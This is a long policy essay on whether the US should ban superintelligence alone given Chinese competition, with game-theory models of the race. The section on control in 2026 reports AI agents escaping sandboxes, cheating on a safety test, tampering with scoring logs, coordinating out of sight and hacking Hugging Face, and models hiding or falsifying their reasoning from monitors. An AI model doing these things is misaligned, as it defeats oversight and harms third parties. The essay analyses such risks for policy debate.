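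By July 2026, DeepSeek and xAI had both fallen to an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI. The French company Mistral, which the December edition did not cover, also got an F. Anthropic was still first, with 2.66 and another C+ (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)).

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has a motive to grade the whole industry harshly. Companies also earn credit on its index for publishing information, so the index may underrate Chinese companies that do safety work without announcing it. The scores rate companies' practices, and a good score doesn't mean that any particular model is safe.

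Premise 6 of the China objection, that a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one, is easier to defend if American companies are more careful. The leading companies matter more than the averages because one of them would probably build superintelligence first. The best American company is well ahead of the best Chinese one on overall practice. But the index grades existential safety separately, and that grade is the most relevant to superintelligence. According to The Independent, no company in either country scored above a D on it in December 2025. Grades that low give little reason to trust any of these companies with superintelligence.

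### Kimi K3's escape from a test environment

In August 2026 an American firm, Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing models) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the model did not try to attack other organisations' websites. Frontier Security's founder said that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails against misuse, which made it "a very good hacking model". Moonshot did not immediately comment.

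American models had recently done worse. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported models escaping from test environments, and those models went on to hack outside institutions. The episode is therefore not evidence that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones.

The incident does show why Chinese companies' habit of releasing model weights matters. Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 afterward, and anyone with a copy can modify it, including any safeguards it has.

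Labenz thinks this is a blind spot in China. Chinese rules apply mainly to the services companies offer the public, not to the underlying models. Officials also believe they could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud providers. Labenz finds that plausible, but no other government has that much control, so a release that Beijing could reverse at home would be permanent everywhere else.

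### Huawei's case for speeding up

On 17 September 2026, five days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports his view that American companies, with their huge computing power, may see risks that Chinese companies cannot, and that Chinese developers might "need to speed up their pace" until they could see those risks too. Huawei's own account of the event, which IT之家 summarised, adds his comment that they might then feel the same way as the leading American companies. He also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

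Xu has a commercial interest, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment that trains advanced models. But he is partly right about the gap. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, also thinks people at American companies may see more dangerous things (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). In July's joint British and American hacking tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

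Still, a Chinese model had reportedly escaped from a sandbox a month before Xu spoke, so Chinese developers can already observe some of the behaviour that alarms Americans. His advice is also dangerous if the worst risks appear suddenly, because a company that takes a danger seriously only after meeting it will be unprepared if it can't stop the first system it loses control of.

Other Chinese companies may be relying on America to solve the problem for them. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers. He said they see American companies doing the hard work on security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expect to "piggyback" on it.

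A unilateral ban could upset that arrangement. If American safety research slowed along with American model development, a Chinese company that moved ahead would have nobody to copy. It might become more cautious, or it might carry on without the safety methods it had been counting on. An American ban would be less risky for the world if American researchers kept working on safety and published what they learned.

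### How far the scientists' concern reaches

Regulators' safety frameworks and the November *Qiushi* article now describe AI that escapes control and threatens human survival, much as the scientists Zeng and Yao do. Logogram points out that debate among Chinese intellectuals often shapes policy before the leadership has decided. That probably happened here, but Chinese officials also read foreign warnings, and nobody has shown which warnings persuaded them.

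Lee, who works at an American think tank on technology competition, finds that Chinese experts on frontier risk have far less institutional authority than security agencies and economic ministries. The security agencies mainly want to protect the Party's control of information, and the ministries want companies to adopt AI quickly. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. For a Chinese developer, the immediate danger is usually that its model will say something politically unacceptable and cost it future business. That danger is much harder to ignore than a capability threshold that might matter in two years.

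jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they will see little need to plan for superintelligence, even while they work on the self-improving systems that could lead to it.

Scientists have not stopped Western companies either. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed the same statement as Yao, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for the means to slow down, but the leading American companies kept building. The main difference from China is that American researchers can campaign openly against their government's policy and try to change it at an election.

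The Chinese government can make AI companies wait. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it stopped them from launching their ChatGPT competitors for about six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules. The companies were eager to catch up at the time, though the delay applied only to launches, not research. So if China's leaders became convinced that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, they could probably make Chinese companies stop, or at least the large ones. But neither the scientists' warnings nor the companies' pledges suggest that China would impose a halt just because America had.

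Kyle Chan thinks foreign pressure is the wrong way to bring about such a change. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as a serious problem for China after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority. If so, Zeng and Yao would be better placed than any American official to persuade them. But clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and gave it a huge export industry. Giving up superintelligence would bring no such rewards, so the danger alone would have to persuade China's leaders.

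## Ask whether whoever came first could control the system

Building superintelligence first is worth it only if the country that does so can keep control of the system. Nobody has shown how to do that, and during 2026 models well short of superintelligence escaped from test environments at several leading companies. This puts premise 5 of the China objection in doubt. It strengthens the case for a ban that includes China, but it doesn't make a unilateral ban safe.

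### Two races with China

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told a US House committee that America was in two AI races with China. The first is a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, which Beall wanted America to win by cutting regulation, getting AI to the armed forces in days instead of years, and keeping American technology away from Chinese military researchers. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity racing against its own creation. He said this race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested talks with Beijing limited to superintelligence, perhaps followed by a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

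Beall's testimony shows that someone can want to beat China at almost everything and still want both countries to leave superintelligence alone. But he asserted, without explaining why, that nobody could win the race to superintelligence. The harms he listed, such as wrecked power grids, incurable viruses and emptied bank accounts, could all come from a hostile government whose AI obeyed it perfectly, in which case the race would have a winner.

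### Why a decisive system would be hard to control

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if what people who want America to race already believe is true. These people believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The paper explains how believing in a decisive advantage should change anyone's estimate of the risk of losing control, but it doesn't estimate that risk itself.

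A system able to overwhelm every army in the world could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it, which makes loss of control worse.

An advantage is decisive only if rivals cannot match it. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up with their own models, or they would see the leader pulling away and use spies or force to stop it. So a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, most likely from AI that does AI research. Such a jump would also make loss of control more likely, because developers would have very little time to find out that their methods of control had stopped working and to invent new ones. A race would leave them even less time, since each country would move people and money from work on control to work on capability.

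Control would be difficult even without the rush. Developers have to specify the goals they want, and even then training may give the system slightly different ones. Many goals, including harmless-sounding ones, would give a capable system a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost anything.

Anyone who says superintelligence would let China rule the world has to explain how Chinese officials would control a system stronger than every army soon after it appeared. This is a serious problem for the domination version of the China objection. It is less of a problem for the military version, since a few months of superiority in cyberattack doesn't require a system that powerful.

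The argument also assumes that both countries are racing. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress could give one country a decisive advantage if it developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they consider that unlikely. A unilateral American ban would make it much more likely. If its main competitor stopped, China could advance slowly enough to test its methods of control and still end up far ahead, unless America noticed in time and could catch up.

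Even if its builders could control a superintelligence, the country might not be able to. A system that gave America an advantage over China would also give the few people running it an advantage over other Americans, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far easier. They suggest that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. A fast, secret project would leave little time to work out how to build it that way. The risk of a coup weakens premise 6, that an American superintelligence would be clearly better than a Chinese one.

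### Aguirre's argument that superintelligence absorbs power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, goes further and argues that nobody could control a superintelligence. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful control as the ability of people to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

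He gives three reasons for thinking that whoever came first could not control the system. First, control is a contest, and people would lose to something faster, more capable and better at strategy, whatever restraints they had imposed at the start. Second, even a system that wanted to help would think too fast, and in too much depth, for people to supervise it meaningfully. Third, competition pushes AI companies to delegate more decisions to AI and to skimp on restraints.

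Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells Aguirre's illustration of the second reason. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. An eight-hour night's sleep would last 400 hours for the staff, or ten ordinary working weeks. Even entirely loyal staff could not wait that long for every decision, so they would find ways to work around the boss. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is trying to build very powerful AI, called this "quite persuasive".

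Aguirre's conclusion suits his employer's campaign for a ban. His first reason holds only if the system's goals conflict with its supervisors', which good enough training might prevent. His second reason doesn't depend on such a conflict, so it is harder to answer. But shareholders keep some control over companies they understand poorly and which act much faster than they do. People might likewise use trusted AI systems to supervise more capable ones. Nobody knows whether that would work with a superintelligence, because the supervising systems would have to be trustworthy too.

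Aguirre's conclusion also doesn't show that China would gain nothing, because a system can be out of its builders' control and still pursue the goals they gave it. A superintelligence trained to serve the Chinese Communist Party might continue to promote the Party's aims, as it understood them, long after any official had lost the ability to correct it. People in other countries might notice little difference between that system and one Beijing controlled, so it would still matter to them who had built it.

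### What happened to control in 2026

The most important evidence so far comes from OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking an internal safety test. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who helped investigate, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate isolated environments were involved between 7 and 13 July. Around 700 took part in the break-in itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

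The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra of METR, another of the investigators, was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scoring system.

OpenAI has said that its staff saw signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents also hijacked accounts on Hugging Face that month and probed the site for weaknesses. So the company had almost two months' warning before the July attack but did not prevent it.

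The investigation also showed how hard it is for people to supervise AI at this scale. The investigators had six days to review the messages and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they had no way to be sure. Cotra called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

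The agents seem to have been pursuing a high score, and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake. Dario Amodei concedes in his September essay that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm, which he thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His prediction doesn't depend on the agents becoming more malicious.

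A government tester has seen this problem in Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by American models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into a public software project. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. We would need the number of tests to judge how often models behave this way.

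### What developers and their staff think of the risk

The developers' own assessments were mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a risk report that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It decided to release the model widely but reserve its most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*).

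A threshold of this kind measures what a model can do, not whether it obeys. Both companies were also judging their own products while preparing to go public. Still, OpenAI's delay was costly, and a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that holds up its own product.

A company could still lose control of a model it doesn't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) cites a report in which Anthropic described using "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, with no plans to release it. A model with that much access to a company's code could do harm even if no customer uses it.

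Some employees are more worried than their companies' reports suggest. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She cites more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, who told her that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Researchers have relied on the reasoning a model writes before it acts to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write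 a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than published tests, and Mills's sources disagree. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that controlling these models is hard.

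### Signs that control is improving

Newer models have behaved much better in some tests. Anthropic checks whether its models will use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, but Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in only 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Such a large drop suggests developers can train some misbehaviour out of a model once they know about it.

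The same model's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so Andrew Yao's warning about deception applies here. Low rates are less reassuring when thousands of agents work together, since a few may be enough to start something that others join.

Amodei is cautiously optimistic. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Cotra thinks developers could stop models from wanting to cheat on tests, but she expects this to take a new science, minimum standards and rules enforced on every company.

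This evidence doesn't show whether people could control superintelligence. The failures of 2026 happened under hurried conditions, and better practice might have prevented them. The improvements came in models that people can still mostly understand and check. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Nobody can test control of a superintelligence without building one. Premise 5 therefore depends on a method of control that doesn't exist yet, and people who rely on the premise should explain why they expect Chinese companies to find one.

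### Amodei's reply

Amodei's September essay treats a Chinese lead as bad for America whether or not China can control the system. In a sentence Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if those projects avoid the risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily.

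The second half is sound if China's AI is powerful enough, but the first half is weaker because "carefully preventing" describes American companies generously. Amodei says in the same essay that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The danger of Chinese carelessness is also an odd reason for America to stay ahead. A Chinese company that would lose control of a superintelligence would do so whether it finished first or second. An American lead would help only if the United States used it to prevent the Chinese attempt, to defend against the result, or to develop methods of control that Chinese companies would then adopt. The first two probably require America to have a superintelligence that it controls. The third is more realistic, since Chinese developers already expect to borrow American safety research, but it requires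 American companies to use their lead to work on safety instead of going faster.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better case for a lead, arguing that a comfortable margin leaves time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a margin would be safe, because Beijing might attack before America's advantage became permanent. Beijing might hold back if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race itself, but then the race would be close and America would lack the margin it needed for safety work. A government might still prefer to face these dangers while ahead.

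### What follows if control fails or succeeds

One country might be able to control a superintelligence even if the other could not. American companies might be more careful, or Chinese companies might have learned from American mistakes by the time they built one. Each country could either succeed or fail at control, which makes four possible cases, and the strength of the China objection is different in each.

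| | China would keep control | China would lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **America would keep control** | Coming first brings a real advantage, and the objection has its full force | Coming first helps America only if it uses its lead to prevent or contain the Chinese system |
| **America would lose control** | Racing brings disaster, but stopping alone leaves the advantage to China | Whichever country builds the system endangers everyone |

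It seems most likely that either both countries could control a superintelligence or neither could. Ideas and methods spread quickly between American and Chinese developers, so if someone in America found a way to control one, Chinese developers would probably soon have it too. If nobody in America had found a way, it would be surprising if a Chinese company with less compute and a smaller safety effort had.

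If both countries would lose control of a superintelligence, only a ban that binds both would remove the danger. A ban in America alone would still do some good, because the companies closest to superintelligence would stop trying to build it. That would delay superintelligence by at least the months that Chinese companies needed to catch up, and perhaps by years more if they slowed down without American models to copy. The delay would help only if people used it to find methods of control or to persuade China to stop.

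Beijing would also have to believe in the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues including Aguirre, models two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. In the model, an uncontrolled superintelligence harms both the developer and its rival, and the harm can be larger than anything the winner could gain. If both governments fear it enough, both pause. But in one version of the game, the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. As Roussel and colleagues point out, governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be smaller than the real one.

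So people who think superintelligence is uncontrollable should work hard to convince Chinese officials. Amodei's way of talking about China may make that harder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter from a freelance policy adviser, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". Governments do negotiate with rivals they have insulted, but the letter cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat.

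If both countries would keep control, the China objection stands, and supporters of a ban have to dispute one of its other premises.

### AI that is short of superintelligence but decisive in war

China might gain a decisive advantage from AI that is weaker than superintelligence and still controllable, which further weakens the reply that nobody could control the winning system.

Aguirre's earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), explains why such AI might be easier to control. Some systems are highly capable in a narrow field, some are general but need constant human oversight, and some act on their own within a limited scope. He thinks the special danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best people. A system that was superhuman at finding flaws in software but could do little else might be extremely useful in a war without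 being able to escape its operators.

China's armed forces are interested in AI far less capable than superintelligence. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that the Chinese army wants to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, and that Beijing sees AI as a chance to disrupt American military superiority.

By Katzke and Futerman's standard, AI would give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it let the country stop that power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Reliably finding every American missile submarine might meet that standard, but shutting down an electricity grid would not. The military version of the objection also covers smaller advantages, which could still let China extract concessions or win a war, for example over Taiwan.

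If both countries keep developing AI and the intermediate stage lasts for years, each will probably match the other's weapons and defences before either can exploit a gap. If the stage lasts only weeks because AI is rapidly improving itself, the leader may have a decisive system but little time to build weapons with it before a system that is harder to control replaces it. If America paused alone, it would stay where it was while China moved through the intermediate stage at its own speed, and China could turn each improvement into weapons that America couldn't match.

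The intermediate case is therefore the best argument against a strict ban that binds only America. It is a much weaker argument against a narrow ban on superintelligence, which would let America keep building military and defensive AI up to the limit. Beall wanted something close to this, with vigorous competition in everything except superintelligence. The intermediate case is also a weak argument against a low limit that binds both countries, such as the one in the MIRI draft, provided that neither cheats.

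Intermediate systems might not be fully controllable either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but they tried to make their own results look legitimate. An army that relied on similar models could receive false reports of success during an operation, or its software could attack a target no commander had chosen. The risk would be as great for China as for America, and it might discourage both from handing important decisions to AI. It would not stop either from using AI for tasks where mistakes were tolerable, such as searching for targets to hack.

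Under a narrow ban, the AI that both countries kept building for defence could also do AI research, so each would have the models, chips and staff to build superintelligence within a short time. Setting the legal limit closer to superintelligence would let America give up less militarily, but it would also leave America with less warning if China decided to cross that limit.

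## Put the choice into numbers

In the table below, which uses invented values, the United States does best if it and China both stop, and worst if it stops alone. Critics of a ban often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. That isn't true with these values, because the United States does better by stopping if China stops too.

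### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the prisoner's dilemma to two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND in 1950. In the game, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both go to prison for longer than if they had stayed silent. If the AI race works like this, each country would want to race even if the other stopped, and an agreement to stop would need some threat of punishment to hold.

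In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a rabbit goes hungry. Neither has a reason to leave a partner who stays, but one may leave for fear that the other will leave first. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement would depend mostly on whether each country could see that the other had stopped.

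You can tell which game someone has in mind by asking whether America should still build superintelligence if it knew that China had stopped. In a stag hunt, the answer is no. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both gave that answer at Davos in January 2026. Amodei has since come out against a pause.

### A table with invented values

All the numbers in this example are made up, and readers should replace them with their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the United States values the possible outcomes like this:

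- a good outcome, in which America builds superintelligence and controls it: 1
- a mutual halt: 0.9
- a world led by a Chinese superintelligence that stays under control: 0.5
- catastrophe: 0

The halt scores slightly below 1 because the world would go without the benefits of superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if both countries race and 20% if only one does, because competition leaves less time for safety work. If both race and avoid catastrophe, the United States wins 80% of the time. China's values are the same with the countries swapped, so it gives 1 to its own controlled superintelligence and 0.5 to an American one.

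A choice's score is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If both race, America gets 0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63. If America stops alone, it gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and if it races alone, it gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | America 0.90, China 0.90 | America 0.40, China 0.80 |
| **America races** | America 0.80, China 0.40 | America 0.63, China 0.42 |

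The right-hand column shows the China objection. If China will race whatever America does, America loses 0.23 by stopping. In the left-hand column, where China stops, America gains 0.10 by stopping too. This is a stag hunt, because each country would rather stop if the other stops and race if the other races. So a critic who says stopping alone is a mistake and a campaigner who says both countries should stop can both be right.

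### Three turning points

**How likely China is to stop.** Let q be the chance that China stops. America expects 0.90q + 0.40(1 − q) from stopping and 0.80q + 0.63(1 − q) from racing. Stopping has the higher expected value once America thinks China is at least about 70% likely to stop too. At 50%, racing is still better, at 0.715 compared with 0.65 for stopping. The chance q covers any reason China might stop, including a treaty, a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in superintelligence.

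The same calculation for China gives only about 17%. China would probably lose a two-way race, so racing against America gains it almost nothing (0.42 instead of 0.40). The 17% figure depends on Beijing valuing a mutual halt at 0.9. Beijing might put the value lower, since Chinese commentators have complained that a slowdown would lock in America's lead. If it valued a mutual halt at only 0.75, it would do better by racing whatever America did.

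If the risk when both countries race rose from 30% to more than about 56%, while the risk of China racing alone stayed at 20%, racing would be worth less to America than the 0.40 it gets by stopping alone. A unilateral ban would then be the better choice even if China were certain to keep racing.

This result is fragile, because whatever makes a two-way race more dangerous would probably make China racing alone more dangerous too. If the risk from China racing alone stays at two-thirds of the two-way risk, the turning point rises to about 71%. If the two risks are always equal, it is never better for America to stop alone, because doing so would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

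**The risk of racing alone.** If racing alone carries only a 5% risk, it is worth 0.95 to America, more than the 0.90 it gets from a mutual halt. America would then race whether or not China stopped, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma from its side. This holds for any risk below 10%. For China to race regardless of what America did, the risk when both countries race would also have to fall, to below about 21%. Otherwise China would rather let America win safely than join a dangerous race it expected to lose.

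Much of the argument over which game applies is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. Dean Ball put the chance of an AI takeover well below 1%, so he should see a prisoner's dilemma, while most people who put it at 20% should see a stag hunt, unless they value the outcomes very differently.

The choice also depends on the value given to each outcome. Someone who thinks a world led by Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as catastrophe should give it 0 instead of 0.5, and would then need to be about 85% sure that China would stop before wanting America to stop. Someone who gives it more than about 0.85 should want America to stop regardless of what China does.

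The 0.9 for a mutual halt is just as open to argument. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post by a signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies would gain from a negotiated slowdown because their customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do. That would raise the value. A reader of another post suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely, which would lower it. If America valued a mutual halt at less than 0.80, America would race even after China had stopped.

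In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that, in their tables, only the order of the four results determines which game it is. In their table representing the case for racing, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that these numbers understate the dangers of racing. If those dangers bring the 4 below the 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The 70% figure above is less robust than the label "stag hunt" because it depends on the exact sizes of the numbers.

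### Why racing erodes safety

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first true AI, and none can choose to stop. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

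The teams also feel some "enmity" towards each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the table above, America gives a Chinese victory a value of 0.5, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is larger than en, the chance is zero. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero.

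If the two teams in the first example learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety. Real companies don't choose a single level of safety, so the percentages mean little by themselves. But the model gives a reason to expect more danger from two racers than from one, and more danger when each regards the other's victory as intolerable.

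### When cooperation becomes possible

Abraham and colleagues model the United States and China as each choosing between careful and accelerated development. They assume that one of the two is certain to build AGI. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x of arriving first, where x is less than one half.

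A country that speeds up while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than the shared loss, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. For example, if A is 1, B is 0.5 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If c is above 0.15, mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate on the better one. Someone builds AGI in every case, so the model describes pacing better than it describes a ban.

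*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion about a complete halt. Its dividing line depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the game a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. In the invented table, winning is 0.1 better than a mutual halt and catastrophe is 0.9 worse, so the dividing line is also 10%.

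The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Ash's better point, which also applies in a stag hunt, was that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and can fire back if another country does. If a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and controls it, a country that stopped has nothing to retaliate with. Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise thought arms control would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. In a stag hunt neither country is tempted to cheat, but if America is wrong about the other country, it still gets 0.40 instead of 0.90.

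Katzke and Futerman also accept that a rational government might race. In their example, America is 90% confident that it can control its own superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it faces a 10% chance of the worst outcome by building and a 20% chance by holding back, so it builds. To make holding back the better choice, cooperation would have to bring that 20% below 10%.

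### Models in which racing still wins

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest case against relying on fear of catastrophe to stop the race. If the race has begun and the rival will deploy AGI regardless, a country suffers the disaster whether it comes first or second. The harm is the same whatever the country decides, so only the prize for coming first can affect its choice. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and that smaller disasters along the way wouldn't stop the race either.

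The invented table shows the same effect if the risk, r, doesn't depend on whether one country races or both do. If China is certain to race, America gets 0.9 × (1 − r) by racing and 0.5 × (1 − r) by stopping, so racing is better at any risk below 100%.

Tan's conclusion therefore depends on taking it as given that the rival will accelerate. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model the choice countries face before a race begins. American companies are plainly racing already, but it is much less clear that the Chinese state is. If China's choice is still open, the left-hand column of the table is still possible and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan suggests that even countries already in a race could get out of it by making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or by sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less frightening.

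*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also arrives at the prisoner's dilemma, but in a different way. It assumes that governments care about their capability relative to a rival's, and scores each country as its own capability minus some multiple of the other's. A country that slows down for safety while its rival continues must then lose. The assumption fairly describes how some politicians talk, but the score contains no term for catastrophe, so the result is not evidence that the risk of catastrophe wouldn't deter governments.

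Roussel and colleagues show that the leader and the follower may see the same pause differently. They set the risk from racing at 15% and calculate how much harm a catastrophe would have to do, compared with the value of winning safely, before a country would pause. If the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, their formulas put that harm at about 1.6 times the value of winning safely if the rival also pauses, and about 8.9 times if the rival keeps racing.

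If the leader instead has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. The follower will join only if a catastrophe would be at least about 3.1 times as bad as winning would be good. In the invented table, by contrast, China needed less persuading than America. The results differ because in their model somebody, probably the leader, still builds superintelligence after the pause, while the table assumes that a halt leaves both countries at 0.9. American negotiators who want China to stop would therefore have to offer it more than a pause that only delays its probable defeat.

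### What a single table leaves out

Countries can watch each other and change course. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, each country can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating too. This threat makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it weakens as AGI gets closer, because building AGI ends the game.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, and if it is high, only pacing can. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide what their internal models do, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to the United States and China.

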